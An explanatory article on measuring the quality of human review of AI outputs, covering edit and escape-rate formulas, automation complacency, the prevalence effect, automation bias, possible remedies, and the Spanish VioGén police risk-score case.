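# Choosing and alarming on operational metrics for human-reviewed AI processes

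## What happens in a human-reviewed AI process, and what is recorded?

In a human-reviewed AI process, an AI system produces a draft, a score or a proposed action, and a person approves, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. For example, doctors review clinic notes that software has drafted from their conversations with patients, and support staff check drafted replies to customers. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes it from "human on the loop" monitoring, in which a supervisor watches the system's aggregate behaviour without having to approve each output.

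A human-reviewed AI process can get worse because the AI system makes more errors or because the reviewers catch fewer of them. Noticing either change requires looking at many outputs together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which works on aggregate data over days or weeks. People doing systemic oversight depend on figures that the process produces as it runs, such as the share of drafts that reviewers edit. How useful those figures are depends on what the process records.

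### One output, from input to outcome

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for logging joint work by people and AI systems, describes a refund request. An AI agent retrieves the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a credit. The credit exceeds a policy limit, so the agent requests review. A reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and notes the reason. The new amount crosses a second limit, which brings in another reviewer. After approval, a second agent issues the credit. The customer may be satisfied, or may write back a month later because the refund covered the wrong item.

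Each stage leaves something in the log, and each leaves something out.

| Stage | What the log can hold | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Arrival time, type of case, weekly volume | Whether the cases have become harder |
| AI output | The draft or score, model version, stated confidence | Whether the output is right |
| Review | Time on review; approval, edit, rejection, abstention or escalation; sometimes a reason | Whether the reviewer examined the output, and whether the verdict was right |
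| Release | The final version, its time, who approved it | Whether an error went out with it |
| Later outcome | Complaints, appeals, reversals, incidents | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |

Many logs hold less than this. Shahid and colleagues point out that teams often save a human edit only as the final text, with no record of what changed, and that a reviewer who declines to decide can look the same as one who ran out of time. Their protocol would store the exact change, the reviewer's reason and the version under review. Better records still do not show whether the output was right. The same draft standard warns against treating a reviewer's override as ground truth, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, and it lists approval without reading among the things it cannot defend against.

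Time on review has the same weakness. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants two exercises with 41 student answers each, all marked by an AI system, and 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. A log of the session would hold the verdicts and times, but it couldn't distinguish an expert who correctly read an easy answer in 15 seconds from someone who only glanced at the mark.

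### The quantities and the two formulas

We call an output faulty if it contains an error that the reviewer should correct, and sound otherwise. These terms let us distinguish what the reviewer did from whether it was correct.

- The **AI error rate**, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are faulty.
- The **catch rate**, *s*, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects.
- The **needless edit rate**, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer changes anyway.
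- The **edit rate** is the share of all outputs that reviewers change, with rejections counted as changes. Where the output is a decision or a score, its usual name is the override rate.
- The **escape rate** is the share of all outputs released with an error that review did not catch.

Every output that a reviewer changes is either faulty or sound. Faulty outputs make up a share *e* of the total and reviewers change a share *s* of those, which contributes *e·s*. Sound outputs make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and reviewers change a share *f* of them. Adding the two gives

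edit rate = *e·s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The escapes are the faulty outputs that reviewers let through:

escape rate = *e*(1 − *s*)

An ordinary log gives the edit rate but none of the three quantities on the right side of the first formula, so a given edit rate is consistent with very different processes. For example, an edit rate of 5.9% could come from a poor AI system with weak review, or from a flawless AI system whose reviewers change 5.9% of its drafts because of personal taste.

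Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the identical formula for the share of people who test positive: the reviewer is the test, the catch rate is its sensitivity, and the needless edit rate is its false-positive rate. Rearranged, the formula gives the AI error rate:

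*e* = (edit rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This works only with estimates of *s* and *f* from elsewhere that hold for the outputs in question. Small samples also make those estimates imprecise. In Edwards and colleagues' worked example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people known to be uninfected.

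### A decline that leaves the edit rate in place

For example, a process might have 500 outputs a week, an AI error rate of 5%, a catch rate of 80% and a needless edit rate of 2%. In an average week, 25 outputs are faulty, and reviewers catch 20 of them and miss 5. They also needlessly change 9.5 of the 475 sound outputs.

Suppose the AI error rate doubles to 10%, perhaps after the model or the mix of incoming cases changes, while the catch rate halves to 40%. (The next section explains why a catch rate might fall.) Fifty outputs a week are now faulty, and reviewers still catch 20.

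| Per week, on average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Faulty outputs (*e*) | 25 (5%) | 50 (10%) |
| Faulty outputs caught (*s*) | 20 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| Sound outputs changed (*f*) | 9.5 (2%) | 9 (2%) |
| **Edit rate** | **5.9%** | **5.8%** |
| **Errors released (escape rate)** | **5 (1%)** | **30 (6%)** |

Six times as many errors get past review, while the edit rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point. Reading the edits would not help much, because about two-thirds of them are real corrections in both periods. A manager who still believes that reviewers catch 80% of errors, and who applies the rearranged formula to the new edit rate, gets an AI error rate of 4.9%, which is slightly lower than the earlier estimate even though the true rate has doubled.

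The two changes in the example were chosen to cancel almost exactly, but the edit rate can mislead even when they don't. If the needless edit rate stays the same, a fall in the catch rate always makes the edit rate lower than it would be from the rise in errors alone, and the edit rate can even drop. If the AI error rate rose only to 6% while the catch rate halved to 40%, the edit rate would fall from 5.9% to about 4.3%, which looks like an improvement, while the escape rate would rise from 1% to 3.6%. The edit rate is also hard to correct for because it can be wrong in either direction. In the example, it overstates the AI error rate before the decline (5.9% against 5%) and understates it afterwards (5.8% against 10%). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same reversal when one AI system grades another's answers. If the grader passes 90% of right answers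 and 30% of wrong ones, the raw score overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

### Early signals and late ones

Some of the 30 escaped errors eventually lead to complaints. If one faulty output in ten does, complaints in the example rise from one every two weeks to three a week. But customers complain only after they have read the reply, found the problem and decided to write, and by then several more weeks of faulty outputs may have gone out.

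Edits, rejections, escalations and time on review are early signals. They describe the reviewer's behaviour and are available as soon as the reviewer closes the case. Complaints, reversals on appeal and defects found after release are late signals. They bear more directly on whether the output was right, but they are incomplete, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of good outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against judging an objection procedure by the number of cases received, since people may not know the procedure exists or may fear the consequences of using it.

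One way to join the two kinds of signal is to record when each defect was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for companies that use AI in their own research. For a random subset of AI outputs, these companies would log whether and how a person reviewed each output, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review, after review but before production, or after production. Tracking defects found after review but before production counts errors that the reviewer missed without waiting for a customer to find them. According to the paper, this count depends on how good the later checks are and excludes errors that no later check can find.

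Where the records are stored also matters. In the refund case, the edit would be in the review tool and the complaint might be in a separate inbox. Unless both have the same case number, nobody can trace the complaint back to the reviewer's decision. Gaube and colleagues report that monitoring degrades when signals are hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems.

### How large is an edit?

The formulas treat each output as either changed or unchanged. This suits a credit score or a fraud flag, but it works less well for text. A reviewer can fix the spelling and leave a wrong conclusion in place, and the log will still record the output as edited.

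The standard measure of change in text is edit distance, the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measure from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where software drafted clinic notes from recorded visits. The vendor counted the words that physicians had added, deleted or substituted and divided by the number of words in the finished note. This denominator has odd effects, such as counting the deletion of 200 words from a 400-word draft as a 100% change. Across the 960 notes with data, the median change was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched.

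Neither figure measures how severe the errors were. The hospital assessed severity in a separate survey, in which physicians rated 356 drafts and judged that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could do serious harm if left in. The errors they reported included an electrocardiogram written up as an echocardiogram and an improper medication dose. Either can be corrected by changing one word. The clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described trimming drafts that were "too wordy" and replacing colloquial phrases with medical terms. These edits can change dozens of words without correcting an error, so a metric that counts changed words will rank the trimming far above the corrected dose.

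A single total of changed words also hides whether reviewers were adding or deleting text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words across 248 notes and deleted 2,274, and the median note had no words deleted. The doctors were mostly filling in what the drafts lacked, but a single total would not distinguish this from removing false statements.

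This polishing also affects the first formula. About 85% of the Davis notes received some edit. If reviewers polish sound and faulty drafts equally often, a draft is as likely to be edited with an error as without one, and the share of notes edited carries no information about the AI error rate. (Edwards and colleagues describe the equivalent failure in a medical test that comes up positive as often in healthy people as in sick people.) To make the edit rate informative for text, an organisation has to count changes of substance separately from changes of wording. Shahid and colleagues propose an optional flag on each override that marks whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision and refined its expression, or replaced the decision. In the refund case, a warmer opening sentence would be a refinement, and changing a refusal to a refund would be a replacement. A high count of either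 kind suggests whether the AI system's writing or its decisions need repair.

### Controls on paper and controls that operate

A reviewer can also approve outputs without an examination that could have led to rejection. This is called rubber-stamping, and it leaves a log of approvals that looks like the log of a careful review in which nothing was wrong.

Auditors faced this problem long before AI. They distinguish a control's design, which is whether the review could catch the error if carried out as prescribed, from its operating effectiveness, which is whether people do carry it out that way, with the necessary competence and authority. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, states that checking for a sign-off provides little or no evidence that a management review works. It also states that auditors may not infer that a control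 is effective because other tests found no misstatements. To test a branch controller's monthly comparison of expenses with forecasts, the alert suggests that the auditor obtain the information the controller used, repeat the analysis and compare the results.

An article on Mondaq, a legal-commentary site, applies the distinction to AI. "AI outputs shall be subject to human review" is a stated control. The operating control is a particular reviewer with the training, information, time and authority to reject an output. Someone who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day does not have these, even if the policy requires review. Evidence that the control operated is separate from both, and an approval record is weak evidence because it may omit what the reviewer saw and why the reviewer agreed.

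In the running example, a reviewer who approved everything unread would have a catch rate and a needless edit rate of zero. The log would show 500 properly signed approvals a week, and 25 errors would go out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's separately measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The comparison is less helpful when the override rate is high. If the reviewers in the example began changing 6% of sound outputs instead of 2%, the edit rate would rise from 5.9% to 9.7% without one more error caught. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends that organisations read correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time invested and a qualitative review of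 cases.

A control that operated in its first month may also stop operating without any change to the policy or the log format. *LAAF* reports repeated warnings in the research literature that review of each output becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent enough.

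## Why do reviewers miss errors they are there to catch?

Psychologists had studied this question for decades, mostly with flight simulators, baggage X-rays and mammograms, before anyone reviewed a language model's output. Their experiments point to four causes of missed errors. Reviewers check a system less once they expect it to be right (automation complacency). They overlook things that rarely appear (the prevalence effect). They follow a machine's recommendation over better evidence in front of them (automation bias). Checking also takes time and attention that reviewers need for other work. A single missed error can have several of these causes, but separating them helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

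### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the classic demonstration in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people did tracking and fuel management by hand in a flight simulation while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those. The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions the routine had missed.

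*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on this work, describes a version with 24 participants in more detail. Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught 14 at the high setting and 9 at the low setting. The researchers told participants in advance that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Detection passed 80% after the fourth block in the variable group but stayed low in the constant group. The researchers then switched the routine off for the last two blocks to simulate a total failure. The constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

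Within the constant group, people whose routine missed 7 malfunctions in every block were not significantly more alert than people whose routine missed 2. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest difference, but the result still counts against the simple view that people become complacent because a machine has performed well. The researchers proposed that when a machine behaves the same way each time, people form an opinion of it early and stop revising it. If so, an AI system with a steady 5% error rate can make reviewers complacent, just as a nearly perfect one can.

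Complacency also depends on what else the person has to do. In the 1993 experiments, participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats attention as the central factor. According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. A support agent who approves AI drafts between phone calls is therefore more likely to miss errors than one who only reviews, even with the same training and drafts.

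### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. The catch rate fell from 93% to 70% only because tools were rarer. People also took less time to decide that a picture had no tool in it when tools were rare.

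How likely people are to catch a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An average catch rate can hide a gap like this. Reviewers of clinic notes might correct nearly every wrong date, which they see daily, and miss most wrong doses, which they see twice a year.

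When targets are rare, people seem to miss them because they become more reluctant to report them, rather than because they lose the ability to recognise them. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of yes-or-no judgements, measures these separately. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before answering "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true effect on the criterion is probably smaller, since small studies reported the most extreme shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. The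 analysis also included fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because the other studies did not report enough data.

When a reviewer's criterion shifts and they demand more evidence before editing, they miss more errors and also make fewer needless edits. The catch rate (*s*) and the needless edit rate (*f*) both fall, so the edit rate drops even if the AI system has not improved.

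It is less certain how strongly this applies to people reviewing AI drafts. Most experiments used pictures, and in many of them participants learned after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the effect larger, probably because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. In a driving-hazard task and a blood-cell task that they describe, the effect appeared only with feedback. Office reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them.

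Without feedback, reviewers can also start flagging too much as errors become rare. When people sort items one at a time along a continuum and one category becomes rare, they sometimes begin to put borderline items into it. A reviewer who no longer sees rude drafts might start correcting ones that are only brisk. This would raise the needless edit rate and keep the edit rate up as the AI system improves.

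Other experiments suggested different causes or found no effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to people getting used to pressing "no target" and pressing it too quickly. They catch many of these slips if they can correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people mentally disengage when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, though its task was fairly easy. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that earlier studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so it isn't limited to students.

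### Automation bias

A complacent reviewer doesn't look. Automation bias also covers the reviewer who looks, or easily could, and goes along with the machine anyway.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The gauges were always correct, and students with the aid knew that the aid was not always correct. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

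Researchers call the first kind of failure an omission error and the second a commission error. In the refund case from the previous section, a reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a policy breach because the AI agent did not flag it. The reviewer would make a commission error by approving a credit for the wrong item while the correct order history was open in the next window. A log of the documents the reviewer opened would not reveal the commission error, because the reviewer had the evidence but gave it too little weight.

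*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that providers do not control some of the causes, which lie in the reviewer's motivation and the organisation around them.

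People also make the reverse mistake and reject advice that is right. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. They warn that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will do which. Disuse has appeared with AI drafts too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots made little use of drafted replies and edited nearly all the ones they used. If one reviewer on a team approves everything and another rewrites everything, their average edit rate may look reasonable even though neither is distinguishing good drafts from bad.

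### The effort of checking

Suppose a proper check of one output takes three minutes. With an AI error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 80%, a reviewer corrects one real error in every 25 outputs, or one every 75 minutes. If the AI error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer stays just as careful, that becomes one in every 125 outputs, or one every six hours and 15 minutes. Checking 500 outputs a week takes 25 hours in both cases. A reviewer with a backlog or a manager looking for savings therefore has a reason to cut those hours, and the reason gets stronger as the AI system improves.

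People also supervise harder tasks less closely. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) automated one of the three simulator tasks at a time and inserted occasional small faults into the automation. Participants were asked to note the faults and report them after the block. They reported 50% of the faults in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management, the most complex task. The exact percentages mean little because each group had only six people and the reports relied on memory. But the order suggests a problem for AI review, since organisations often most want AI help with work that is laborious to check.

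AI drafts do not always save the reader time, either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. AI drafting may therefore not free up the time an organisation is counting on for careful review.

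### Experiments with flawed AI drafts

The most direct evidence on written drafts comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

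More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity cannot explain this result. The experiment also cannot isolate automation bias, because it had no group answering the messages without AI, and some physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. It was small and involved a single hospital system. Still, a catch rate of about one-third among qualified professionals is a reason not to assume that review removes most errors.

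Biro and colleagues also reported that the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They therefore edited the other 55–65%, but fixed only about a third of all the faulty drafts. In roughly a quarter of cases, a physician edited a faulty draft and left the error in. The formula for the edit rate in the previous section assumes that any change to a faulty output corrects it, which can be badly wrong for written drafts. Here, counting every edited faulty draft as a catch would have put the catch rate at about 60%, nearly twice its real value.

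In 2026, the workplace software company Atlassian tested whether polished writing hides flaws. Its study measured how people respond to the style of a draft rather than to an AI system's own mistakes. The company asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws: it had no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by fewer requests. One group read a rough version, another read an AI-polished version, and a third read the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback.

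Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to criticize. These are relative differences, and the company's account does not include the share of readers who flagged each flaw. An AI model coded the participants' written answers, which adds some uncertainty. Managers and people over 45 showed little or no effect.

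The polished version also took 62% more time to review, so time on review can be a misleading sign of care. A team could switch to an AI system that writes longer, smoother drafts, see review times rise, and conclude that reviewers were being more thorough when they were catching fewer errors.

### What happens to escapes when the AI system improves

If the catch rate *s* stayed fixed, the escape rate, *e*(1 − *s*), would fall in proportion to the AI error rate *e*, so cutting errors to a fifth would also cut escapes to a fifth. But the prevalence effect and the growing amount of review needed for each catch both suggest that *s* will fall as errors become rarer, which would offset part of the improvement.

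The figures from Wolfe and colleagues show how large that part can be. At 50% prevalence, people missed 7% of the tools, so 35 of every 1,000 pictures contained an unreported tool. At 1% prevalence, they missed 30%, so 3 of every 1,000 did. Tools became 50 times rarer, but unreported tools became only about 12 times rarer. The loss is substantial, but the person at the end of the process is still much better off when fewer errors go in.

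The running example can illustrate the same effect in a review process. In it, the AI error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%. (The 50% is assumed for illustration, because there is no experimental figure for this kind of work.) The last column shows a relapse, where a later change to the model or the cases raises the AI error rate back to 5% but reviewers still catch only 50% of errors. The needless edit rate is 2% throughout.

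| Per week, 500 outputs | Original process | AI improves, review unchanged | AI improves, catch rate falls | AI relapses, catch rate stays low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 5% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Catch rate (*s*) | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Faulty outputs | 25 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Errors released | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Escape rate | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Edit rate | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 4.4% |

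While the AI system is performing well, the weaker review lets through 1.5 more errors a week, which few organisations would notice. Even reviewers who caught nothing would release only 5 errors a week, the same as the original process. The edit rate hardly helps to distinguish the two middle columns, because it differs between them by only 0.3 percentage points, or between one and two edits a week.

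When the AI's error rate returns to its original level, the process releases two and a half times as many errors as it did originally. The edit rate rises from 2.5% to 4.4%, and someone watching recent weeks might investigate. But a manager who compares 4.4% with the original 5.9% would think the process was still better than when it started.

The 1992 simulator experiment suggests that reviewers would recover their old habits only partly, at least at first, if errors became common again, since the constant group improved after the total failure but did not catch up. A presentation hosted by NASA describes the general pattern, in which more automation brings greater benefits while it works and greater problems when it fails.

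A smaller improvement in the AI can let more errors through even without a relapse. If the AI error rate only halves, to 2.5%, the escape rate exceeds the original 1% once the catch rate drops below 60%. In general, escapes increase whenever the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the AI error rate shrinks. That did not happen in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, where the miss rate grew about fourfold and prevalence fell fiftyfold. It is more plausible when managers widely advertise a modest improvement, because reviewers' expectations may then change more than the error rate does.

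Reviewers can also lose skill over a longer period. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine practice that keeps operators competent, then relies on them to step in when something unusual happens. Someone who has answered customers' letters for ten years can often tell that a draft is wrong because they would have written something else, but a new employee who has only ever approved drafts can't make that comparison. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, and short laboratory sessions can't test her argument properly. Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) found no lasting harm to performance when people returned to manual control after ten minutes of automation, but a skill is unlikely to fade that quickly. Reviewers who lost skill this way would still spend as much time and effort on review, so a manager could not detect the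 loss by checking whether they were still working carefully.

### Which remedies raise the catch rate?

Telling people to be careful has not worked well. The simulator participants became complacent even after an explicit warning that the automation was unreliable. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in breast screening, and adds that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this behaviour.

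Holding reviewers accountable has mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues with professional pilots, accountability imposed from outside made no difference, but pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A sign-off that names the reviewer may therefore add little for professionals who already consider themselves responsible.

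Some forms of surveillance and slowing down have also failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Filming them improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets, and forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate it either. Adding a second searcher gave inconsistent results and roughly doubles the cost.

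Inserting known targets has worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations by Wolfe and colleagues. Only one improved detection of rare targets. It used short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants got feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues compared such bursts with single known targets scattered through the work. Each of their 102 participants searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of them, once with and once without 50 additional trials. Both methods raised detection on the ordinary displays. The effect was statistically large, with the intervention accounting for about a quarter of the variance in hit rates not explained by other factors in the analysis. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Participants also spent about 8% longer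 on displays without a target (2.99 seconds against 2.76), which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the inserted trials helped mainly with the kind they contained more often. Further tests indicated that the insertions work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. If an organisation seeds its review queue with wrong dates, reviewers may therefore become more attentive to wrong dates but little better at catching missing allergy warnings. The seeded errors may also raise the catch rate that they are supposed to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that insertions did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

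Another approach is to change the question reviewers are asked. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants picked the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back when other researchers added a second step in which participants decided whether the chosen item was a target. A review form could ask for the most doubtful statement in each draft. On this evidence, reviewers would look at the sentence containing the error more often, but they might still decide it was fine.

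Incentives can help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency still had more influence than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from motivation and from false feedback, which in earlier work meant telling people that they had missed targets when they had not. An employer who did this would deceive reviewers and encourage needless edits. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

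The most promising remedy for complacency is to have people do the task themselves from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-established way to prevent it. In a drafting process, this could mean sending a random 5% of cases to staff without an AI draft, which in the running example is 25 replies a week written from scratch. This would also preserve some of the practice that Bainbridge worried people would lose. The evidence comes from simulators, so an organisation that tries this should measure the catch rate before and after.

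The easiest remedy in these experiments is Atlassian's, a label presenting the polished proposal as an early draft, with a request for feedback. The company says that this almost entirely removed the effect of the polish, leaving readers about as willing to criticise the proposal as they were the rough version. But each participant read only one document, and a reviewer who sees the same label on 500 drafts a week may soon stop noticing it.

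## What do review figures from deployed systems show?

Published override rates from working systems range from below 1% to above 90%. An override rate alone is not a reliable measure of how often a system is wrong, because reviewers who rubber-stamp its output can bring the rate near zero, and reviewers who dismiss it by habit can bring the rate near 100%. Separating system errors from reviewer habits requires a separate measurement of errors, which few of the figures below include.

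### A police risk score in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports her partner or former partner will suffer violence from him again. A police officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and fills in a form with several dozen items, such as whether the man used a weapon. A formula weights the answers and assigns a risk level. That level determines her protection, from occasional follow-up calls at the lowest level to 24-hour surveillance at the highest. VioGén is a weighted questionnaire, much simpler than a language model, but like a reviewer of AI outputs, the officer can overrule the result.

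Nearly everyone who writes about VioGén reports that police keep its automatic risk level in about 95% of cases, but the figure may come from a single count made in the system's first seven years. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (AlgorithmWatch, 2020) takes it from a 2014 study. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) credits a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, probably the same study. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) reports that police have changed only about 5% of the ratings, and cites Eticas. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (New York Times, 2024) attributes the 95% to officials, so it may rest on a newer count, but it gives no period.

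At one point, Eticas' audit also changes the figure's meaning, from police keeping 95% of ratings to 95% of police officers choosing not to alter the score. If every officer raised one rating in 20, police would keep 95% of ratings while every officer was exercising some judgement. If 5% of officers raised every rating and the rest raised none, the overall percentage would be about the same, but most women would have an officer who never departed from the formula. Unlike the overall percentage, a breakdown by officer would distinguish these cases.

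According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers may also raise the level but never lower it, and they have to write an additional report justifying the disagreement. A 5% override rate therefore includes no corrections of ratings that were too high. It measures how often officers thought a woman was in more danger than the formula indicated and also thought the difference was worth writing the extra report. Workload probably affects the second judgement. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is assigned more than 100 victims.

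Is 5% too low? The formula from the first section gives a partial answer. The override rate is *e·s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, and the last term can't be negative, so *e·s* can't exceed the override rate. Dividing by *e* gives an upper limit on the catch rate:

*s* ≤ override rate / *e*

If VioGén rates the risk too low for 5% of women, a 5% override rate could mean that officers catch every one of those mistakes. If it rates the risk too low for 20%, they catch at most a quarter of them, and fewer if some of the increases were unnecessary. We can't tell whether the 95% acceptance rate is reassuring or alarming without knowing how often VioGén rates the risk too low.

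Even when officers think carefully before agreeing with the formula's score, they may miss their own mistakes, because they typed in the answers it uses. Over 80% of the women interviewed for Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reported problems with the questionnaire, and many women are in shock when an officer asks them the questions. The Times describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated at low risk in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. A police report noted that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and neighbours told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them. An officer who compared the score with the completed form might have found nothing wrong, because neither contained the missing information.

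Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to the Times that people state their own decision before seeing the machine's. Besides helping with bias, having officers record a level first would let the ministry count how often they disagreed with the formula and how often they then gave way. At present, the record is the same whether an officer independently agrees with the formula or defers to it.

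### What happened to the women whom VioGén rated low

According to Interior Ministry figures that the Times reported in 2024, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk in VioGén and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. These percentages are not error rates, because some women correctly rated at low risk will still be harmed. A "low" rating may be accurate for a group in which 14 of every 100 women are harmed again. Whether that group should be rated low depends on how much danger should entitle a woman to patrols and surveillance, which is a question about policy and police budgets.

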